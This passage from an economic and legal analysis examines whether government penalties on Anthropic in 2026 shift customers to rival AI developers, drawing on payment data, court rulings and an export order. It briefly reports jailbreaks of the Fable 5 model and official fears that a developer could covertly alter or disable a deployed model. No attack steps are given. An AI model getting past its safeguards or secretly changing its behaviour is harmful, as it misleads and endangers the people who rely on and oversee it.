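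Firms that use a second AI model may not be ready to switch to it. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model on Microsoft's Azure cloud rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were only experimenting with the others. These figures count models rather than developers. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so a firm with two models often had no backup outside OpenAI.

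Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of moving between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "minimal". *Up the Stack* agrees that switching costs are low today, but expects the industry to change as it matures and warns that business customers may become locked in. If that happens, a penalty will drive away fewer customers at first, and those who leave will be harder to win back.

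Government agencies face the same obstacles to switching as other customers, but they must also follow procurement rules and can use a model for sensitive work only after it has security approval. There may be few approved alternatives, and a developer approved for secrecy and reliability isn't necessarily more careful about how its models are used. But one official can order a whole department to drop a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, whereas businesses normally decide individually. The OpenRouter, Azure and survey data don't report government customers separately, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a government switches or what it chooses.

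### What business payments show

The best regular data on AI use by American businesses come from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for its customers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) draws on Ramp's figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now includes in its public database. Ramp builds its index from the payments of more than 85,000 firms (Ramp, 2026). Software reads the merchant names and individual items on receipts and bills, and a firm counts as an AI user in any month when it pays for at least one AI product, however much it spends.

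This leaves out free tools and employees' personal accounts. It also misses much of Google's business, because many firms get Gemini as part of their Google Workspace plans, as Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* acknowledges. In the other direction, Ramp's customers are probably keener on AI than most firms, an objection that Ramp (2025) called "a fair criticism" when it introduced the index. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) put adoption at 50.4% when the US government's own survey put it at 18.9%, although the two also measure different things. Comparisons over time need care as well, since Ramp changed how it tracks individual vendors in June 2026, as explained in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

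*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a newsletter by Ramp's lead economist, has the newest figures. In October 2026, 56.8% of firms paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. So at least 28.6% of firms paid both, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. Most firms that a penalty might drive away from Anthropic therefore already have an account with OpenAI, the developer whose safety ratings are closest to Anthropic's. If they moved their work there, the outcome would resemble the mildest case in the invented market, where all the lost business went to B.

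The share of firms paying SpaceXAI, the new name for xAI, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. The more firms that have a SpaceXAI account, the more easily business diverted from a safety-focused developer can move to one with much lower safety ratings.

Earlier Ramp data suggest that businesses were mostly adding providers, not replacing them. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI in January 2026, and that each company lost about 4% of its customers a month. The overlap is the better evidence that many firms had added a second provider. Ramp also took the similar cancellation rates as proof that customers were not leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, but the rates do not prove this, because customers could have been moving in both directions, and a firm can shift nearly all its work without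 canceling anything.

Counting firms also doesn't measure how much revenue is at stake. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. If a few of those large customers cut their use of Claude by 90% but kept paying for some of it, Anthropic's adoption figure would not change.

Ramp's separate data on token spending can show such shifts, for a smaller group of firms that use its tool for managing AI costs. Anthropic's share of their spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in the four weeks to 23 October, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Most of the change came from prices rather than customers leaving OpenAI. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42%, compared with 16% for Anthropic, while its share of tokens fell by only three points. Because the total number of tokens grew by 37%, OpenAI was processing about 27% more of them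 than a month earlier.

### How many businesses use Chinese open-weight models

Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists their main attractions as much lower prices, the ability to adapt them to a company's needs, and more control over company data. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Even so, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled an average of 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Either the tests miss something that customers value, or customers value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support.

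Ramp does not directly count the businesses that use open-weight models, including Chinese ones. It counts those that pay model-serving platforms, which provide access to such models. Among AI-using firms, 4.5% paid these platforms in January 2026 and 6.1% did in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* says that businesses buying AI for the first time were still choosing American developers. By August, the share of AI-using firms paying the platforms was 6.4%, or 3.6% of all firms on Ramp, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Some of those firms use the platforms only for closed models, so the figures probably overstate the use of open ones, but they can also miss firms that run downloaded models on their own machines.

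Few of these firms had given up closed models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that in June, 96.4% of the platforms' customers also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and 93.2% paid Anthropic. Combined with the August figures, this suggests that about 8% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also had an account with a model-serving platform, far fewer than had one with OpenAI. Most businesses therefore seem unlikely to choose open-weight models first.

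The share of usage that could move to open models may be much larger than 8%, because the firms involved are heavy users. In June, the median customer of a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all AI-using firms. These firms already know how to use open models, and some could move a lot of work to them if Claude became more expensive or less reliable. Interest is also still growing. DeepSeek appears twice on the October list of Ramp's fastest-growing software vendors, alongside platforms that route requests to cheaper models (Kharazian, 2026, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*).

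### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy is an early example of how users respond when a government acts against one AI product. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after making changes to satisfy the regulator.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers' output in Italy and elsewhere in Europe around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that get around internet blocks by making a user appear to be in another country. The economists concluded that people quickly found ways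 past the ban but lost working time in doing so.

The size of that initial drop is uncertain. Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. If some people worked better without the tool, they had little reason to look for a replacement, so part of the lost usage may have stopped instead of moving to another tool.

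Other workarounds also used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, remained available. An Italian programmer built a site, PizzaGPT, that passed questions to OpenAI through its service for software developers, which the block did not cover. Users had few alternatives to OpenAI, since Google did not release its chatbot, Bard, in Italy until July. The ban is therefore better evidence of how people evade a restriction than of how they choose between rivals. Someone facing a similar ban in 2026 would have many more products to choose from.

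Evasion makes the effect of a penalty harder to measure. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a connection in another country would have looked like a lost user in Italy and a new one abroad, even though OpenAI had not lost the customer to a rival.

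## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Italy's regulator acted against OpenAI to get stronger protection for users, whereas in 2026 the US government penalized Anthropic for refusing to remove two limits on how the military could use Claude. This is an unusually direct test of the claim because the government penalized a precaution and made clear that it would buy from developers who didn't insist on one.

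### The dispute over two prohibitions

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the military used it in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

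By January 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms to let military users analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and strike it without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted both prohibitions removed. In talks about a new deployment it asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and on 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

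Amodei did not object to military work as such. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes would be grave. He also thought AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

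Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

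Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. It kept Anthropic's products out of purchases for national security systems. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War". Under Hegseth's version, Anthropic could have lost every customer that also sold anything to the military. Under the letter, it risked losing only the military part of those customers' work.

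### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" whose maker had become hostile. In his account, the risk grew during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a say in operational decisions, and took the dispute to the press while private talks continued. He also said that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, which he considered clearly permitted.

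Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had raised the questioned operation with a military software supplier. Government lawyers added that even a contract on the department's terms would not have removed the danger, because Anthropic could secretly train its moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it.

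The government's supporters focus more on who should make decisions about war. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that these decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

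This is a serious argument for buying from another company, because a commander can't inspect a model's training and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. It is a weaker argument for labeling Anthropic a saboteur, and the evidence before Lin mostly favored the company on that point. Anthropic cannot view, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. Michael wrote on 2 March that Anthropic posed an unacceptable threat, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

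### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws, and challenges to them are heard in different courts. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. From then on, the Pentagon could bar Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but civilian agencies could use Claude again.

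| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose possible sabotage counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was Anthropic heard in time? | No | Yes |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

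The difference in wording probably helped the government in Washington, where it did not have to present Anthropic as an adversary. The judges also focused on different facts. Lin looked at why the government had acted. She noted that the department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years, given the company a top-secret clearance and praised its models, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

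In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague decided that the department had enough support for its conclusion. They reasoned that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had read some of this history differently. The incident that government lawyers cited most involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

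Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law with hostile states in mind, and that it did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

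Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon free to give its own work to rivals. Lin's orders never required the department to buy from Anthropic, and she stressed that it may choose any vendor. A victory would, however, protect Anthropic's sales to other companies that use Claude in their military contracts.

### Who took the defense work

The Pentagon moved most of its work within a few months. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. In September, according to Constantin, the department's technology chief estimated that roughly nine-tenths of its classified AI work had moved, and he expected to finish the rest before October. The two figures measure different things, so they don't give a rate of progress. The department's order had allowed 180 days, which ran out at the start of September,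 before the move was complete.

Very little of this business seems to have vanished. The department said it planned to replace its dependence on one provider with "a diverse suite of AI capabilities", and nothing suggests that it meant to use less AI. In the invented market's terms, v was close to zero for this customer. With v that low, harm falls only if the companies that gain the business are, on average, at least as careful as Anthropic.

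OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was hardly a neutral judge, since he was writing about a rival within hours of losing the business to it. The following week he apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views, but added that OpenAI itself had come to describe the announcement as confusing.

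Hegseth's January instruction is better evidence than either company's account. He required "any lawful use" language in all of the department's AI contracts, so a replacement supplier had to accept the term Anthropic refused unless he made an exception. The new terms were therefore almost certainly looser on the two disputed uses. A supplier may still build technical safeguards into its model, but Trump narrowed that option in June when, according to Constantin, he barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approves first. That rule also applies to any developer that signs a permissive contract and later regrets it.

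How much extra harm follows depends on how the Pentagon uses the models, because the old and new terms differ only for legal uses that Anthropic would have prohibited. If the department never lets a language model choose targets or search through Americans' data in bulk, the change has no practical effect. If it does, the model's reliability matters as much as the contract, and OpenAI scores close to Anthropic on technical safety. A large share for xAI would be more worrying, given its low safety ratings and permissive stance on military use. The department's figures for the work it moved do not show how much went to each developer.

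The Pentagon would have bought the same replacements on the same terms if it had simply let the contract lapse. The additional business that the designation diverted from Anthropic came from other customers who stopped using Claude. Within days, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, Treasury ended all use of its products, and the Department of Health and Human Services asked employees to identify alternatives. One Anthropic partner, whose annual contract was worth several million dollars, switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

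Some of that business was recoverable. After Lin's injunction, the government became interested in Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual skill in finding security flaws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited April news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to deploy it, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A sufficiently better product can evidently bring customers back even while their superiors are calling its maker a threat.

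The penalty did not change Anthropic's position on the two prohibitions. Anthropic told Hegseth that no amount of punishment would, and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. The penalty's effect on other companies is harder to observe. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and another industry group, CCIA, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A developer considering asking the Pentagon for its own limits now knows it could be penalized for insisting on them. That deterrent could matter more than the contracts that changed hands, because it affects suppliers that never lost a customer.

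### Consumers moved toward Anthropic

Consumers initially responded in Anthropic's favor. On 28 February, the day after the ban, Claude reached first place on Apple's chart of free US apps, ahead of ChatGPT. Barbara Booth concluded in an article carried by LightSource that the dispute had helped Anthropic's brand with the public. Campaigners were also urging people to boycott ChatGPT around this time.

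First place on an app chart is good evidence of a burst of interest, but not of a lasting change in usage or revenue. The chart reflects recent downloads rather than continued use, and someone who installs Claude may go on using ChatGPT as before. New users of a free app also bring in little money.

Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and OpenAI's deal all came on the same day, which makes it difficult to tell why people downloaded Claude. Some may have sympathized with Anthropic, and others may have been angry at OpenAI. If anger at OpenAI had been the main motive, Google's Gemini should have gained as well. It stayed further down the chart, which weakly suggests that Claude had an appeal of its own, but curiosity about a company in the news would also have favored Claude over Gemini.

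Whatever the motive, this movement counts against the claim. The penalty publicized a precaution that many people evidently liked, and it drew some of them to Anthropic. This effect depended on the reason for the penalty, since few consumers would switch to a company that the government had punished for leaking users' data.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The $200 million Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $100 million a year, about 0.5% of the company's annualized revenue in early March, which unnamed sources in the same article on LightSource put at nearly $20 billion. Anthropic stood to lose far more business from its other customers. It told Lin's court that more than a hundred businesses had contacted it with doubts about being associated with the company. If the full ban stood, it expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense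 contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue overall.

Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, because it was asking for emergency protection and had to show serious harm. It also had a reason to reassure its customers, and on 5 March Amodei told them that the vast majority were unaffected. The statements are compatible because the estimate was based on Hegseth's broad ban and the reassurance on the narrow letter. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that in April the D.C. Circuit described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

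By the autumn, Anthropic had months of sales data and a legal duty to warn investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, quotes its warning that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events". The warning gives no dollar amount. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic told investors the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list every plausible danger in the risk factors section of a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that large losses had occurred.

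They don't show up in total revenue either. The table combines estimates from several sources, and all the figures are annualized, meaning they project a short period's revenue over a full year.

| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| A few weeks before early March 2026 | about $14 billion |
| Early March 2026 | nearly $20 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
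| End of July 2026 | $65 billion |

The May figure comes from Quartz (2026), and the December and July figures come from You and Bye. Revenue a little more than doubled in the two months or so before the ban took effect, and again in the two or three months afterward. Growth slowed only after May, when the government already had a second dispute with Anthropic, over exports.

These figures rule out a collapse, but not a loss of the size Anthropic feared. Its annualized revenue grew by about $27 billion between March and May. If it would have grown by $30 billion without the dispute, the dispute cost Anthropic $3 billion a year, and the figures would not show it.

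### Business customers

Ramp's index of company payments shows that Anthropic's customer numbers also grew. In April, the first full month after the injunction, 34.4% of the American firms in the index paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, putting Anthropic ahead for the first time. Anthropic's share reached 43.5% in July and 44.8% in October.

The April lead is the most reliable of these findings because it compares two companies in the same month by the same method. Ramp changed how it tracks vendors in June, so part of the nine-point rise between April and July may come from the new method. The later figures are more comparable with each other, and they show a gain of only 1.3 points in three months. OpenAI's share was also higher in October, at 40.6%, than in April. The June change may account for part of that increase too, but an increase is not what one would expect if Anthropic were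 growing mainly by taking OpenAI's customers.

Anthropic was already growing very quickly before the ban, mainly for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Booth describes its coding assistant, Claude Code, as one of its fastest-growing products, with billions of dollars in annualized revenue from developers and large companies. Her article appeared within about a week of the ban, so nearly all the growth it reports must have come from customers who had signed up before. The ban helped Anthropic with consumers, but its lead in April doesn't show that the ban also helped with businesses. The company was growing fast enough that it could have taken the lead whether the dispute helped, hurt or made no difference.

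The index doesn't measure how much each firm spends, so it would also miss a defense contractor that did exactly what the Pentagon wanted by moving its military work to another model but keeping Claude for its programmers.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't isolate the dispute's effect on Anthropic, because the dispute also affected OpenAI, which gained a Pentagon contract and faced a boycott at the same time. If one firm in a hundred had switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's share of firms would have risen by one percentage point, but the gap between the two companies would have changed by two, doubling the apparent effect on Anthropic.

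A better approach would be to compare companies that have military contracts, and so had a legal reason to drop Claude after 27 February, with companies that don't. Federal contract awards are mostly public, so Ramp or a researcher working with its data could match contractors to other firms of similar size, industry and past spending on AI. The effect of the ban would be the change in spending on Claude among contractors minus the change among the matched firms. In a hypothetical case where spending rose 5% among contractors in March and 20% among the matched firms, the ban would have reduced Anthropic's growth among contractors by about 15 percentage points, even though spending grew in both groups.

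The court rulings make this test stronger than usual. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings lasted only four weeks, until Lin blocked it on 26 March, while the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work continued. If fear of the broad ban had driven contractors away, the gap between the groups should have opened in March and partly closed from April. A gap that was already growing in January would suggest another cause, such as contractors adopting AI coding tools more slowly.

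The same data could be used to measure diversion. If contractors' spending on Claude fell relative to the matched firms' spending, their spending on OpenAI, xAI and platforms that host open-weight models should have risen relative to those firms, and the size of each rise would give a diversion ratio for this type of penalty. After adjusting for price differences, spending that didn't reappear elsewhere would count as diversion to the outside option.

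This method would miss any effect that was the same in both groups. A bank with no government business might have avoided Anthropic to stay out of political trouble, or chosen it out of admiration for the refusal. To measure that, researchers would need customers who had not heard about the dispute, and by the end of February those must have been hard to find in the United States. Customers in countries where the story got little attention might be a rough substitute, if Anthropic's sales there had been growing at a similar pace before the dispute.

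## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

The second government action against Anthropic concerned a product that officials considered unsafe. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Anthropic's best product was off the market for those 18 days while its rivals kept selling theirs, so the suspension is a natural experiment in where customers go.

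### How the order worked

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that use it to protect their systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. They told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon had little to gain from exaggerating, since it is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

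The next afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

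The letter applied to people inside the country because US rules treat revealing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately, so the only sure way to comply was to turn the models off for everyone. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Eastern Time, and he received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model that the order did not cover.

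Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had supported a worldwide ban before. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives only answers, not the trained parameters or the code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the order ended.

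If letting a foreigner use a model online counts as an export, the government could issue a similar order against any American developer's closed models. It can't switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A company that fears another order therefore has a reason to prefer open-weight models, one it wouldn't have after an ordinary price rise.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

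In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on Friday, while an Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic did not take them down when first asked.

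Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic's findings are correct, the order did not keep attackers from getting this particular help.

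Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they covered only the technique in Amazon's report. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found a potentially more serious problem. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a researcher at the institute, who said on the day of release that his team had built a jailbreak within hours. After two more days of testing, the jailbreak sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task. He called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic says nobody has found one. It isn't known whether the British result influenced the order.

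A ban based on nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, because American criminals can use one too. It makes more sense as a response to an earlier disagreement over Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations that would get access, then added about 50 more after officials had approved it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, report that Lutnick gave that risk as the reason in his letter, which fits the dispute over access better than it fits Amazon's finding.

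### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before and passes them to Opus 4.8.

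In terms of the accounting identity, the order changed Anthropic's conduct as well as its sales. The classifier probably did little to reduce harm if Anthropic is right that other models offer the same help. Anthropic's other commitments may matter more. It agreed to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could make competitors more careful too. These commitments reduce risk only if the testing leads developers to fix the problems it reveals.

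OpenAI's next release also changed. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company offered its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 organizations and, at the administration's request, had told the government which ones were taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the staggered release "reasonable" but "not optimal". The wider release followed in July. An executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to submit advanced models for review before release, so OpenAI might have faced the same request even if Anthropic had not been penalized. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that disagreed with officials over a release. If that made it more willing to accept a limited launch, the penalty led a rival to take more care, contrary to the fourth step of the claim.

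### Where users went

Customers could most easily switch to another Claude model. Opus 4.8 was already available through their existing accounts, and they had been using it until a few days earlier. Those who switched gave up some capability but brought no business to a rival. There are no published figures on how many did so, although Anthropic's overall usage gives some indication.

*Quantitative Analysis*, a post on a personal website, has the most detailed figures. It uses OpenRouter's daily data to calculate each developer's share of prompt tokens, the text that users send to models. Fable 5 was on sale for only the first few days of the second week.

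| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax and Tencent | 25.6% | 28.8% | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| All prompt tokens | 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |

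The post concludes that most of the 3.1 percentage points of share Anthropic lost after the second week went to GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released just after the order. But Fable 5 launched in that second week, and curiosity would have pushed usage up. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its usage rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because the whole market was growing. Google and DeepSeek lost more share than Anthropic over the same period, although the government had taken no action against either.

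The daily figures also suggest that GLM's growth came mainly from the release of GLM-5.2, not from the order. If developers had turned to Z.ai because Fable 5 was gone, its older model, GLM-5.1, should have gained users straight away. Instead its usage fell from about 63 billion prompt tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion on 13–15 June. It jumped to 231 billion on 16 June, the day GLM-5.2 was announced, according to the post. A cheap new coding model can grow quickly without government action, as Grok Code Fast 1 did in 2025. The order may still have made developers more willing to try GLM-5.2.

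Market shares don't show which company's customers moved to which competitor. OpenAI's share rose by 1.6 points after the second week, so the same table is also consistent with half of Anthropic's loss going to OpenAI. The data also have errors. The post gives Z.ai no share in early June, although its own figures for GLM-5.1 work out to nearly 2%. The listed companies' shares add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves almost no room for xAI. This gap is serious because a move to xAI would be among the most worrying outcomes.

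Business card payments seem to show a large shift to OpenAI, but it began before the order. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026), from a company that provides payment cards to businesses, found that OpenAI received about 42% of AI-platform spending in the 30 days to 24 June, up 31 percentage points from roughly the previous three months. The order was in force for only the last 12 of those days. Among heavy-spending software companies and startups, the share that paid only Anthropic had already fallen from 76% in April to 57% in May.

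The shift to OpenAI then reversed. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at 47.6% for all of June and 67.9% for July. Customers may have returned to Anthropic once Fable 5 was back, but payments to OpenAI also appear to have risen. Total spending in the data more than doubled between the two months, and combining the shares with Slash's spending index suggests that payments rose by about a quarter for OpenAI and nearly tripled for Anthropic. Slash warns that occasional large bills make its monthly figures volatile, and a few such bills could have moved the shares this much without any customer changing provider.

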